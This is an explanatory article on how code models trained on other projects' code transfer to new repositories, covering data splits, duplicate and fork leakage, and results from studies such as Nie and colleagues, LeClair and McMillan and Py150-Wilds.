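# Training code models on other projects' code, and testing whether they transfer to new projects

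## What it means for a code model to transfer between projects

A code model is a machine-learning model trained on source code, often along with related text such as comments, bug reports and the history of changes. Programmers use these models to complete a line as they type, summarize a function in plain English, or flag code that may contain a defect or a security hole. Coding agents carry out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. The training material comes from projects. A project is software developed as a unit, usually one repository (which stores the code and its history) plus its forks and copies.

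Transfer between projects means using on one project what a model learned from others. It matters because the project where a programmer uses a model is often missing from the training data. A company's internal code is private, and a new project has hardly any code to learn from. *Black-box context-aware code completion* (van Dam, 2024) reports that completion models tend to struggle in private repositories absent from their training data, and in projects that use different library versions from those in that data.

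### Where knowledge of a project enters

Suppose an accounting company has written a helper function, `open_ledger`, that exists only in its own project. In eight of every ten calls, the first argument is `tenant_id`, the customer's identifier. When a programmer types `open_ledger(`, the model has to predict the next token, which is the unit in which it reads code and can be a name, a bracket or part of a word. The rules of the programming language do not determine the answer, so the model needs some information about this project. It can get that information from pretraining, fine-tuning or the context supplied at the time of use.

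Pretraining is the long initial training run. The model trains on billions of tokens by doing a simple exercise, such as predicting the next token or filling in a blank, without being trained for a particular task (Ahmed and Devanbu, 2022, *Learning code summarization from a small and local dataset*). If the accounting company ever published its repository, the pretraining data may include calls to `open_ledger`.

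Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as functions paired with good summaries. The examples can be cross-project data, which comes from projects other than the one where the model is tested or used, or project-specific data, which comes from that project. Cross-project data is much more plentiful. CodeXGLUE, a standard collection of code tasks, has between 25,000 and 252,000 cross-project summarization examples for each programming language, while Ahmed and Devanbu note that a single project sometimes has no more than a few hundred examples.

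Context is the text sent with the request, such as the open file or other files that a search tool has fetched. Adding context doesn't change the model. As van Dam points out, a language model has no access to the project beyond this input, so it can't use the definition of `open_ledger` if that definition is in a file that no tool fetches. Fetching files takes computing time on every request. Fine-tuning on the project takes more, and someone has to repeat it as the code changes.

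### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Transfer between projects involves two separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether a model works on a project absent from its training data. The second is whether data from other projects improves the model's performance on that project.

Suppose a model completes 60% of calls correctly on an unfamiliar project. It works there, after a fashion. But if it already scored 60% before its developers added two hundred other projects to the training set, those projects contributed nothing. Another model might climb from 15% to 30% with the same addition. Few programmers would want to use it, yet the other projects doubled its score. The quantity at issue is the transfer gain, the change in score on held-out projects caused by adding training data from other projects. If S(B) is the score after training on some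 base set B, and C is the added cross-project data, then

$$\text{transfer gain} = S(B \cup C) - S(B).$$

It takes two training runs to measure, and it can be negative.

Both questions depend on how researchers divide their examples into a training set and a test set. A mixed-project split divides the examples at random, so one project can supply both training and test examples. A cross-project split keeps all of a project's examples in the same set. A time-segmented split trains on older examples and tests on newer ones. Under a mixed-project split, some calls to `open_ledger` land in the training set and others in the test set, so the score doesn't measure how the model would do at a different company. A time-segmented split within one project suits a team that wants to fine-tune on its own past work. For that reason, Ahmed and Devanbu sorted each project's functions by creation date and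 trained on the oldest 80%.

### Why code differs between projects

*Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) stresses that software developers can create any identifier they like (the name of a variable, function, class or the like), whereas English speakers mostly use words that others already use. In *Mining Source Code Repositories at Massive Scale using Language Modeling*, Allamanis and Sutton (2013) measured how often new identifiers appear, using 14,807 Java projects from GitHub, of which they set aside 3,817 whole projects for testing. Even with a training set of 264 million lines, a test project introduced on average 56 new identifiers per thousand lines. Some identifiers, such as `requiredSnapshotScheduling`, are specific to one project, while short names like `i` and `str` are common everywhere. The researchers were still surprised by how much vocabulary the test projects shared with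 the unrelated training projects, which gives a model some vocabulary it can reuse in a new project.

For five Java projects, Ahmed and Devanbu took the 100 oldest functions and the next 100, and compared the identifiers in the two groups using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names in both groups together. The index ranged from 0.10 to 0.19 within a project and from 0.03 to 0.08 between projects. They describe the within-project figure as always two to five times higher, which slightly overstates the difference, since one project had 0.10 with itself and 0.07 with another project. Even within a project, more than four fifths of the names in the two groups combined appeared in only one of them, so a project's past code is a partial guide to its future code.

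Names are the most visible difference between projects, but projects also differ in their internal interfaces, the functions and classes through which one part of the software uses another. A correct call depends on the order of the arguments and on what the call returns. Projects also have conventions for naming, layout and error handling. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) treats these conventions as partly local. It combines a model trained on a broad collection of code with another trained only on the application at hand, so that a suggestion needs a high probability under both.

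Finally, patterns repeat close to where they started. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) describe how developers invent names in one part of a program, and how those names then recur, in the same phrases, in that part and the parts nested within it. On that account, the most useful predictions vary within a project, so they change when a programmer moves from the accounting company's billing code to its login code.

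### How researchers score code models

Five measures recur in this field.

- Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.
- F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are really defective) with recall R (the share of defective items that the model flags) as 2PR/(P + R). It suits rare defects: if 2% of functions are vulnerable, a detector that flags nothing has 98% accuracy and an F1 of zero.
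- BLEU measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text written by a person, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Ahmed and Devanbu cite experiments in which people began to notice a difference at about 2 points.
- Perplexity is, roughly, the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is still choosing at each step, so lower is better.
- Resolve rate is the share of tasks for which an agent's code change passes the required tests.

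SWE-bench Verified is the best-known source of resolve rates. It consists of 500 human-checked tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. In each task, an agent must fix a real reported issue.

Perplexity has a logarithmic twin, cross-entropy, which gives the average surprise per token in bits. For a text of n tokens,

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1 \ldots a_{i-1}),$$

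and perplexity is 2 to the power H. One bit more means twice as many candidates. In the accounting example, a model that gives `tenant_id` its true local probability of 0.8 pays 0.32 bits for that token. A model that learned only from other projects might give it a probability of one in a thousand, and pays about 10 bits.

### Early measurements

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) used n-gram models to measure how predictable code is. These models predict a token by counting how often it followed the same few tokens in the training code. A trigram model uses the two preceding tokens. If `open_ledger (` occurs ten times in the training code and `tenant_id` follows eight times, the estimated probability of `tenant_id` is 8/10. A correction called smoothing reserves a little probability for sequences that never occurred in training.

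Hindle and colleagues tested n-gram models on ten Java projects of about 62,000 to 1.5 million lines each. English text needed just under 8 bits per token even with long n-grams, while the Java projects typically needed 3 to 4 bits and some fell below 2. To check whether Java's rigid grammar explained the whole difference, they trained a trigram model on each project and tested it on each of the other nine. If grammar explained it all, the models should have predicted other projects about as well as their own. For all ten projects, however, the model trained on the project itself predicted it better than any model from the other nine.

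Hindle and colleagues repeated the exercise with 593 packages from the Ubuntu operating system, grouped into ten kinds of application such as mail, graphics and web. The 2016 reprint of *On the Naturalness of Software* reports 3 to 4.5 bits per token within a kind of application and medians of 5 to 5.5 bits across kinds. In perplexity, that is roughly 8 to 23 candidates per token within a kind and 32 to 45 across kinds. They concluded that even a new project can draw on code from its own domain.

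The direction of these results is convincing, but the size of the gaps is less so. The researchers held out 10% of the lines for testing, so the training and test lines came from the same snapshot of the same project. A programmer writing new code has no such snapshot. In the Ubuntu comparison, splitting by lines also lets one package supply both training and test lines, so some of the advantage credited to a shared domain may come from a shared project. Each "foreign" Java model learned from a single other project, so the experiment shows that a model from one project works less well on another, but not how much a large pool of other projects would help.

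Hindle and colleagues also built a suggestion tool for Eclipse, a program for writing Java. They held out 40 files in each of five projects, trained the trigram model on the rest, and merged its suggestions with Eclipse's. When the tool offered six suggestions, the merged list gave 33% to 67% more correct suggestions than Eclipse alone for tokens of up to six characters, and 3% to 16% more for longer ones. About half of the correct suggestions were not Java keywords, and they call these project-specific. But their examples include `println` and `IOException`, which are part of Java's standard library and appear in many projects, so half is better read as an upper limit on the project-specific share.

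A year later, Allamanis and Sutton trained a trigram model on over a billion tokens from 10,968 projects. It averaged 4.9 bits on test projects that were not in the training data. They compared this with 6 bits for the earlier cross-project models and called the improvement in perplexity an order of magnitude, but perplexity fell only from 64 to about 30, roughly a factor of two. The two figures also come from different test projects, so the difference between them does not cleanly measure the gain in transfer. It still suggests that training on more projects helps, and another finding from the study makes this more believable. After the model had learned what it could of Java's syntax, more data kept helping because it taught the model more about how programmers use identifiers, an effect that shared libraries would produce.

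Tu, Su and Devanbu took up the repetition inside a project in *On the Localness of Software* (2014). They argued that ordinary n-gram models miss a special property of code, that its regularities cluster locally, and they added a cache, a second small model built from counts in the nearby code. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) sets out the formula:

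$$P(t_i \mid h, \text{cache}) = \lambda\, P_{\text{ngram}}(t_i \mid h) + (1-\lambda)\, P_{\text{cache}}(t_i \mid h).$$

Here h is the preceding tokens and λ sets the balance between the two models. With λ at one half, the outside model's probability of 0.001 for `tenant_id` and the cache's 0.8 average to about 0.4, and the token's contribution to cross-entropy drops from 10 bits to 1.3. The cache clearly improved both cross-entropy and the accuracy of suggestions on code. Such caches bring no improvement in English, which suggests that localness is a feature of how people write software and not of text in general.

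Modern models already capture much of this benefit. When van Dam paired a large language model with an n-gram model of the current project, the large model captured localness better from the open file alone than the n-gram model did from the entire project. Adding the n-gram model brought only small gains, mainly from identifiers. A comparison of training sets that withholds the open file will therefore tend to overstate the benefit of project-specific training, because in ordinary use the open file would provide part of that benefit.

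### Three reasons for a high score

A model that completes `open_ledger(` with `tenant_id` gets the same score whether it used general skill, knowledge of the project, or recall of the answer. With general skill, the model sees in the open file that the function's first parameter is a customer identifier and chooses the available variable `tenant_id`, as it would in any project. With project knowledge, it follows a habit learned from fine-tuning on the company's older code, where eight in ten such calls pass `tenant_id`. That habit helps with future calls at this company but not elsewhere. With recall, it reproduces the answer from a copy of this same file, including the test line, in its training data.

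Recall can appear to perform best. On the two calls in ten where the programmer passed something unusual, skill and habit will often fail, but a memorized line is still right. However, recall does not help a model predict a line that nobody has written yet.

Which of these should count depends on the intended use. A company that will fine-tune a model on its own repository has good reason to credit knowledge of the project. Someone who wants a model for projects not seen in training should credit only general skill, and needs a test that excludes the other two. A cross-project split of the fine-tuning data is only a partial solution, because it doesn't remove copies of the test code stored under another project's name or prevent pretraining exposure, the presence of a test project's code, issues or fixes in the model's pretraining data. Ahmed and Devanbu faced the problem of pretraining exposure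 when they selected projects. The models they meant to compare had been pretrained on CodeSearchNet, the source of CodeXGLUE's summarization examples, so they took projects only from the test portion. They could do this because they knew what the models had been trained on.

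## Choosing how to divide projects into training and test data

The right way to divide the data depends on where programmers will use the model. The test should withhold whatever the model will lack there, such as the code of a particular project or anything written after a certain date.

### From the intended use to the split

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, match data splits to the ways an imaginary developer called Alice might use a model to write comments for her functions. If Alice has commented only part of her code, she can train a model on that part, along with examples from other projects, and run it on the rest. A mixed-project split fits this case because the training data includes code from the same project at the same point in time. If she has never written a comment, she can train only on other projects, so a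 cross-project split fits. Or she may comment each function as she writes it, using a model that her company trained on all the code available up to some date, including hers. This case needs a time-segmented split because the model is used on later code from a project in its training data.

Of the 18 earlier papers that Nie and colleagues examined, 15 used a mixed-project split, 4 used a cross-project split and none used a time-segmented one. The mixed-project split is the most common, but it is also the hardest to match with a real user. When a random split covers many projects and several years, project A's code from 2020 can help a model predict project B's code from 2019, and vice versa, whereas a developer working in 2019 would have had no code from 2020.

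A model can also meet a new project at a later date. The accounting company would be in this situation if it bought a completion tool whose vendor had trained the model on public code up to last spring. Its programmers would then use the tool on private code that they write in the autumn. To imitate this, a researcher has to divide the examples by project and by date at once. If each example comes from a project p and has a date t, then

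$$\text{train} = \{(p,t): p \in P_{\text{train}},\ t < t_1\}, \qquad \text{test} = \{(p,t): p \in P_{\text{test}},\ t \ge t_2\},$$

where the two groups of projects do not overlap and t₂ is no earlier than t₁. The date condition matters even though the projects are separate. If a popular library renames a function in June, other projects' code from July contains the new name. A model trained on that code will look better prepared for a new project than any model that a company could have bought in May.

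Nie and colleagues describe this combined split but leave the experiment to others. They consider it less realistic for users, since someone who has older code from the project would do better to train on that code. That is true of companies that train their own models, but many companies buy a model that is already trained, and the combined split most closely matches their situation.

Two repositories from one company may share libraries, conventions and staff, so dividing data by project may not fully separate training from test data. Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, note that CodeSearchNet, a large public collection of functions and their descriptions, is divided by project, so one organization can appear on both sides. They removed these overlaps from the JavaScript part. Then they fine-tuned CodeT5,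 a model with 700 million parameters, on 32 examples from either the project or organization being tested or a random other one. When the model summarized code from an unseen project, it scored 16.8 BLEU with the local examples and 5.8 with the random ones. For an unseen organization, the scores were 17.7 and 6.3. The two gaps are about equal, but only 15 projects and 8 organizations had enough functions to test, so a modest difference between the gaps could easily have been missed. Even so, a vendor that sells to new companies has good reason to hold out whole organizations for testing.

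### Splitting by function and splitting by project

LeClair and McMillan (2019), in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization*, investigated why published scores disagreed so much. One existing model scored 6.3 BLEU on one set of Java functions and 25.3 on another. The two sets differed in many ways, including size and the treatment of rare words, so LeClair and McMillan varied only the split. Their data was 2.1 million Java functions, each with a one-sentence description, from more than 28,000 projects. They split this data at random four times by project and four times by function, and trained the same standard translation model on each version.

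The average was 17.41 BLEU with the split by project and 23.02 with the split by function, an increase of nearly a third. Random variation between splits does not explain the difference, because the lowest of the four function-split scores (20.97) was well above the highest project-split score (17.99). LeClair and McMillan had expected splitting by function to raise scores, because methods in one project share vocabulary and patterns. A random split can even put one version of an overloaded method in the training data and another (same name, different parameters) in the test data. Leaving automatically generated code in the data had a much smaller effect, raising the project-split average to about 18.

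They call the extra points false because a summarization tool for new projects would never have trained on those projects. They make an exception for a tool inside a programmer's editor, which has access to the project, as long as the experiment trains only on earlier code. If a programmer asks for a comment at revision 75 of a project that eventually reaches revision 100, the experiment may train only on revisions 1 to 74. So part of the gap between 17.41 and 23.02 could be a real benefit to some users, but a random split can't show how much because it ignores dates.

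Another limitation of the experiment is that the two kinds of split also had different test functions, and some functions are easier to describe than others. This probably matters little with test sets of about 100,000 functions and four draws of each kind, but it could distort the results of a smaller study.

### One set of test examples for two splits

Nie and colleagues designed their experiment to remove this difficulty. They collected 77,475 methods with comments from 160 active Java projects, using snapshots of each project from the start of 2019, 2020 and 2021. They then prepared the data in six steps.

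1. They cut each project by date into examples from before 2019, examples added during 2019 and examples added during 2020.
2. They divided each of these pieces at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation (tuning the model and deciding when to stop training) and 20% for testing.
3. Separately, they assigned whole projects to training, validation and testing in the same proportions.
4. They assembled a training set for each split. The mixed-project set took the training share of every project, the cross-project set took everything in the training projects, and the time-segmented set took everything from before 2019. The test sets followed the same logic: the test share of every project, everything in the test projects, and everything from 2020.
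5. For each pair of splits, they kept the examples that belonged to both test sets.
6. They cut the three training sets at random to the size of the smallest, 50,879 examples, and removed test examples that exactly matched a training example.

Suppose the accounting project is one of the test projects, and one of its methods is in the random 20% test share. That method belongs to both the mixed-project and the cross-project test sets. The mixed-project training data includes other methods from the accounting project, while the cross-project training data includes none. Both models are trained on the same number of examples and tested on the same method, so the difference between them is the composition of their training data. Nie and colleagues had to intersect the test sets in pairs, because intersecting all three would have left far less than 4% of the examples.

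Nie and colleagues tested three models that write comments and two that name methods, training each three times. The table gives results for the strongest comment model, a Transformer, and for both naming models, Code2Vec and Code2Seq. For names, F1 measures the overlap between the parts of the predicted and real names. The last column comes from a stricter test, in which they also removed examples that were more than 90% similar to a training example in both code and comment (or name).

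| Splits compared | Model and measure | Exact duplicates removed | Close matches also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-project / cross-project | Transformer, BLEU | 58.1 / 14.1 | 26.8 / 13.1 |
| Mixed-project / cross-project | Code2Vec, F1 | 57.9 / 16.7 | 23.3 / 11.7 |
| Mixed-project / cross-project | Code2Seq, F1 | 46.5 / 33.0 | 37.1 / 30.4 |
| Mixed-project / time-segmented | Transformer, BLEU | 65.6 / 56.3 | 21.4 / 14.6 |
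| Mixed-project / time-segmented | Code2Vec, F1 | 63.7 / 56.2 | 23.0 / 12.5 |
| Mixed-project / time-segmented | Code2Seq, F1 | 46.9 / 42.9 | 31.3 / 29.3 |
| Cross-project / time-segmented | Transformer, BLEU | 14.3 / 56.1 | 11.6 / 15.1 |
| Cross-project / time-segmented | Code2Vec, F1 | 13.0 / 53.9 | 8.0 / 12.0 |
| Cross-project / time-segmented | Code2Seq, F1 | 28.8 / 40.6 | 26.1 / 28.5 |

With only exact duplicates removed, the Transformer scored four times as high under the mixed-project split as under the cross-project split. It reproduced the programmer's comment word for word in 41.1% of cases after mixed-project training and in 1.7% after cross-project training. Comments in this collection average about twelve word parts, so a model that writes 41% of them identically has very likely seen many of them before.

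### Why two models changed places

On the same test methods, Code2Vec scored higher than Code2Seq under the mixed-project split (57.9 to 46.5) but lower under the cross-project split (16.7 to 33.0). Nie and colleagues attribute this to how the models produce names. Code2Vec picks a complete name from those in its training set, while Code2Seq builds the name from parts.

If several classes in the accounting project have a method called `closeTenantLedger`, a mixed-project split will probably put one of those methods in the training set, and Code2Vec can return the whole name. If the accounting project is new, no training project contains that name. Code2Vec can at best return a similar name from another project, such as `closeLedger`, while Code2Seq can still combine `close`, `tenant` and `ledger`, because each part is common. A researcher who used a mixed-project split to recommend a model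 for new projects would therefore choose Code2Vec, which scores half as high as Code2Seq on new projects.

The choice of split can also hide a difference between models. After time-segmented training, the Transformer scored 62.1 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference text, while Seq2Seq, an older comment model, scored 59.6. This difference was statistically significant. After cross-project training, the models scored 21.6 and 21.2, and the difference was not statistically significant.

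Mixed-project scores remain inflated after near-duplicates are removed. Even in the last column, the Transformer scores twice as high with mixed-project training as with cross-project training. But Code2Seq and Code2Vec no longer change places, although Nie and colleagues write that their findings survive the removal. Once the close matches are gone, Code2Seq beats Code2Vec in every comparison. The same happens under another filter, which removes test examples whose comment or name appears in the training set.

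This doesn't quite make the original result an artefact. Code2Vec can only return names from its training data, and both filters remove almost all the cases in which one of those names is exactly right. Under the mixed-project split, the 90% filter reduced its exact matches from 42.7% to 0.1%. Programmers do reuse names, so a team that wants suggestions inside a familiar project might still prefer Code2Vec. Code2Seq is better for names that are new to the project, whichever split is used.

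### Whether cross-project scores understate usefulness

All the models did better after time-segmented training than after cross-project training. Nie and colleagues conclude that cross-project results may underestimate how useful a model would be to a developer like Alice, who works on one project over time. The difference appears very large for the Transformer, which scored 56.1 BLEU after time-segmented training and 14.3 after cross-project training.

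The lead shrinks from 42 points to 3.5 in the last column of the table, where the scores are 15.1 and 11.6. That is still more than the roughly 2 points that people notice, so the direction of the conclusion holds, but the size of the original lead depends almost entirely on close matches.

Many of these matches probably result from the sampling rule. Nie and colleagues merged two examples from different years only if the code, comment and name were all identical. If someone changed one line of a method in 2020 but not its comment, the new version counted as a new example, even though the old version and the same comment could be in the training set. A model could then get a perfect score by repeating the old comment. In practice, nobody would have asked for a comment, because the method already had one. Other matches are more legitimate, because a programmer who copies and adapts a method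 does need a comment for the new version, and the old one may be suitable.

The filtered scores also suggest that the copies were mostly within the same project. Filtering removed about 65% of the shared test examples for comments, yet in the comparison with the mixed-project split, the Transformer's cross-project score fell only from 14.1 to 13.1. This means the removed examples were easy for a model that had trained on the same project, but not much easier in general.

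The cross-project score does not underestimate the model's value on a project it has never seen. For the accounting company with a bought-in tool, 14.3 is a much better estimate than 56.1, and may be slightly too high, because the cross-project training set included other projects' code from 2020. The time-segmented training set contained earlier code from every test project, so its advantage over the cross-project set is mostly the value of project-specific data, including the copies.

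### Py150-Wilds: completion in new repositories

Comments are free text, and programmers vary in how they write them. Code completion is a more constrained task. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, included it among ten tests of how models cope when the data in use differ from the training data. Their dataset, Py150-Wilds, has 150,000 Python files from 8,421 GitHub repositories. An older version had divided the files without regard to repository, and they divided it again:

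| Set | Files | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 79,866 | 5,477 |
| Validation, familiar repositories | 5,000 | drawn from the training repositories |
| Test, familiar repositories | 20,000 | drawn from the training repositories |
| Validation, new repositories | 5,160 | 261 |
| Test, new repositories | 39,974 | 2,471 |

Koh and colleagues used CodeGPT, which had already been trained on CodeSearchNet. Some repositories appear in both collections, so they put all of those in the training set, then drew the rest at random. They fine-tuned CodeGPT to predict the next token from up to 256 tokens of the same file, and scored it on class and method names, which are mostly what programmers want from a completion tool.

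CodeGPT predicted 75.4% of these names correctly in new files from familiar repositories and 67.9% in new repositories, a gap of 7.5 points. Across all tokens the gap was 4.9 points, from 74.5% to 69.6%. Brackets, commas and keywords are much the same in every repository, so counting them understates how much harder it is to predict the tokens that matter in a new one.

This comparison tests one trained model on two different sets of files, whereas Nie and colleagues compared two training sets on the same examples. Koh and colleagues prefer to keep the test data fixed where possible. If the new repositories happened to contain harder code, even a model trained on them would be less accurate there, and the gap would overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. They accepted the simpler comparison for Py150-Wilds because they had assigned thousands of repositories at random, which should make the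 two groups about equally hard. With only a dozen repositories, random assignment could easily leave one group harder than the other.

They also tried three training methods designed for this kind of problem, treating each repository as a group. CORAL penalizes a model when its internal features have different averages and correlations in different groups. IRM penalizes features that would need a different final classifier in each group. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups where the model does worst.

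| Training method | Familiar repositories | New repositories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | 67.9% | 7.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 65.9% | 4.7 |
| IRM | 67.3% | 64.3% | 3.0 |
| Group DRO | 70.8% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

All three methods narrowed the gap between familiar and new projects, but they also lowered accuracy on new projects. IRM has the smallest gap because its accuracy fell by 8 points on familiar projects and by nearly 4 on new ones, leaving it with the lowest accuracy on both. Anyone who reports only the gap could mistake this for progress, so they need to report accuracy on new projects as well.

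The gap in Py150-Wilds is far smaller than the fourfold difference for comments. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that CodeGPT reads the preceding part of the file, where many of the project's names have already appeared. A model that writes a comment from a single method has much less information about the project.

### Projects, dates, authors and code structure

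A new project differs from the training projects in its authors, period, structure and names. If one of these differences caused most of the difficulty in transferring, researchers could build their test sets around it. Li, Chen and Yang (2021), in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, compared changes of period, project and author on the same two tasks, naming methods and filling in missing code. For time, they trained on versions of seven Java projects from 2013 and tested on versions from 2016, 2019 and 2021. For projects, they trained on one project and tested on another, using three such pairs. For authors, they trained on the files of one main contributor to Elasticsearch, a search engine, and tested on those of three others.

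| What changed | Relative fall in accuracy, naming methods | Relative fall in accuracy, filling in code |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.3% to 2.7% | 0.1% to 2.6% |
| Author | 1.0% to 49.0% | 0.3% to 7.1% |
| Project | 4.3% to 57.6% | 17.0% to 23.0% |

Changing the project reduced accuracy the most, in the worst case from 47.4% to 20.1% on naming. But the comparison is uneven, because the tests on later dates contained many files from the training set. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most files in a project stay unchanged from one version to the next. The results of Nie and colleagues suggest that the effect of time would look bigger with the copies removed. The project tests, in contrast, were especially hard because each model had learned from only one project. Losses also varied widely within each row, although the smallest were only 4.3% on naming for one pair of projects and 1% for one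 pair of authors.

Later benchmarks look more closely at code structure, but their programs don't come from projects. In *CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), the model has to recognize which programming puzzle a program solves. For one set of Python solutions, accuracy fell by 0.06 points when the test programs came from new programmers and by 4.9 points when they had later dates. It fell by 25.8 points when they had unusual syntax trees (the nested structure of statements and expressions) and by 36.5 points when they had unusual tokens. Hu and colleagues made these last two tests hard by choosing the most atypical programs for them. All these figures are for a simple network, and larger pretrained models lost less accuracy. The successor to *CodeS*, *CodeS+* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds finer differences in complexity, such as the number of branches and steps in a program's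 flow. It finds that fine-tuning methods meant to reduce these losses have limited benefit.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to five pretrained models and seven tasks in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution*, but again did not test across projects. Testing on code by new authors or from later dates mostly made little difference, and in one set of puzzles the models did slightly better on the later programs. Unusual syntax lowered accuracy by 12.6 to 15.7 points in one Python collection but raised it by 1 to 2 points in another. Changed tokens lowered performance more consistently. When the models searched for Python code using an English description, rewriting the code with different tokens but the same behavior lowered the ranking score by 30 to 41 points out of 100.

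None of this measures a change of project directly, but it fits what Li and colleagues found. The models' performance drops most when names and other tokens change, as they do in a new project. A time-segmented test within known projects, or a test on new authors in one of them, leaves most of the vocabulary unchanged, so neither can replace a test on new projects.

A team also cannot rely on software to detect that a project is unfamiliar. In the 2026 experiments, tools for detecting unusual input scored below 59% on the programs with unusual syntax, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, even where the models' accuracy had dropped sharply.

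### Validation has to follow the same rule

Researchers use the validation set to choose between models, to set quantities such as the learning rate and to decide when to stop training. If it comes from projects in the training data, they will choose whatever works best on those projects. For example, a team that compared the two naming models on a mixed-project split would pick Code2Vec, which gets an F1 of 16.7 on new projects, while the other model gets 33.0. Testing on new projects would measure Code2Vec's score correctly, but the team would already have chosen the worse model for new projects.

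Koh and colleagues therefore chose their settings on the 261 validation repositories, which appear in neither the training set nor the test set. CodeGPT's accuracy on class and method names was 68.0% there, almost identical to the 67.9% on the test repositories. On validation files from familiar repositories it was 75.5%, which overestimates accuracy on the test repositories by 7.6 points. The validation projects also have to be different from the test projects, because otherwise the team tunes the model to projects that are supposed to be new.

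Following the rule does not guarantee an accurate forecast, because a few unusual projects can change an average a lot. Nie and colleagues had only 160 projects in total, which left few for validation. Under the cross-project split, Code2Seq scored an F1 of 23.6 on the validation projects and 32.7 on the test projects.

For a time-segmented split, the validation examples should date from between the training and test periods. Nie and colleagues validated on 2019 data and tested on 2020 data, and the Transformer's BLEU fell from 62.2 in validation to 56.4 in testing, so validation scores may somewhat overestimate performance on later code. When the target is a new project at a later date, the validation examples should also come from projects that appear in neither the training nor the test set.

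The table below matches each use with a split and a typical error.

| Intended use | Split for validation and testing | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| A project the model has never seen | Cross-project | Copies of the test code remain in training projects under other names, and the score is too high |
| The unfinished parts of a known project, at one moment | Mixed-project | Readers take the score as a forecast for new projects |
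| The future of a known project | Time-segmented | Lightly edited old functions count as new ones |
| A new project at a later date | Cross-project and time-segmented together | Training projects include code from after the cut-off date |

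## Finding related repositories and duplicated code before the split

A cross-project split works only if the researcher knows which repositories belong to the same project, and repository names don't reliably show this. On GitHub, anyone can make a fork, which is a copy of a repository and its whole history. Many forks are nearly identical to the original because their owners made them only to propose a small change. If the original is in the training set and a fork is in the test set, the model is tested on code it was trained on.

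Other copies have no label. Developers paste whole libraries into their projects, teachers hand out templates for homework, and some frameworks generate nearly the same start-up files in every project that uses them. A project can also continue under a new name. The repositories of the database systems MySQL, MariaDB and Percona Server, for example, share part of their history.

### How much public code is copied

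Lopes, Máj and colleagues counted copies across GitHub in *DéjàVu* (2017), which is reprinted in Máj's *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (2023). They downloaded 4.5 million projects in four languages, excluding projects listed as forks in GitHub's records. Of the 428 million files, only 85 million were distinct. The abstract puts the share of copied code at 70%, but those counts give 80%.

| Language | Files | Distinct files | Distinct files with a near-duplicate | Projects with at least 80% of their files in another project |
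|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 million | 60% | 46% | 9% |
| C and C++ | 61.6 million | 27% | 43% | 16% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 29% | 32% | 11% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 6% | 39% | 31% |

To find near-duplicates, Lopes and colleagues first merged files that differed only in comments and spacing, then looked for pairs with 80% of their tokens in common. Tiny files explain little of the duplication. The empty file was the most common, with about 2.2 million copies in Python alone, but dropping every file under 50 tokens barely changed the duplication percentages.

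The most copied files in each language came from a handful of well-known libraries. In JavaScript, 78 of the 80 files examined came from packages that developers had downloaded with NPM, the language's package manager, and stored with their own code. Some libraries also contain copies of other libraries, so copying one of them brings in several. Near-duplicates had more varied origins. Of 20 random pairs in Python, 17 were start-up files generated by Django, a web framework. In C++, several dozen students had each uploaded the same homework template instead of forking it.

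Well-known projects also contain duplicated files. Among the 10,000 projects with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks), exact copies made up 9% of the files in Java, 28% in Python, 41% in C and C++ and 44% in JavaScript. Deleting a list of famous libraries isn't enough to remove the duplicates, because at least half of the files that projects copy from each other originate in small and medium projects, according to *Beyond Dependencies* (2024).

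Developers rarely write down where a copy came from. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) found a recoverable origin for only 4.3% of copies, and for 10% of copied libraries. The copied sources were often out of date, by a median of 155 days, so a copy may not match the current version of the original. Finding copies therefore requires comparing histories and code.

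### Linking repositories through their history

Git, which records the history of most projects, saves changes as commits. Each commit has an identifier computed from its contents and the history before it. Two people almost never produce the same commit independently, so a commit shared by two repositories is good evidence that one descends from the other or that both descend from a third.

Mockus, Spinellis and colleagues (2020), in *A Complete Set of Related Git Repositories Identified via Community Detection Approaches*, applied this idea to 116 million repositories. They linked repositories that shared a commit and grouped all those connected by a chain of links, so if A shares a commit with B, and B shares another with C, all three belong to one group. The largest group had 13.9 million members, most of them unrelated. The next largest had 28,193.

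Git lets people push any history into any repository, so a few repositories that hold the histories of several projects can link thousands of projects together. Some developers use one repository to back up everything they have written. Others combine several projects to build one product, as in a version of the Chromium browser that also holds the history of the video software FFmpeg. Mockus and colleagues removed many of these linking repositories, along with commits that appeared in more than a thousand projects, and still had a group of 9.6 million projects.

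They then switched to community detection, which groups repositories that have many links among themselves and few to the outside. This cut the largest group to 354,920 repositories. They tested the result on 1.65 million forks whose parents they had learned only afterwards. Only 1.9% of these forks belonged to families that the method had divided, and in the largest of those families, 9,222 of 9,245 relatives were still together. But this test detects only missed links, not false ones, so a method that put every repository on GitHub in one group would pass it perfectly.

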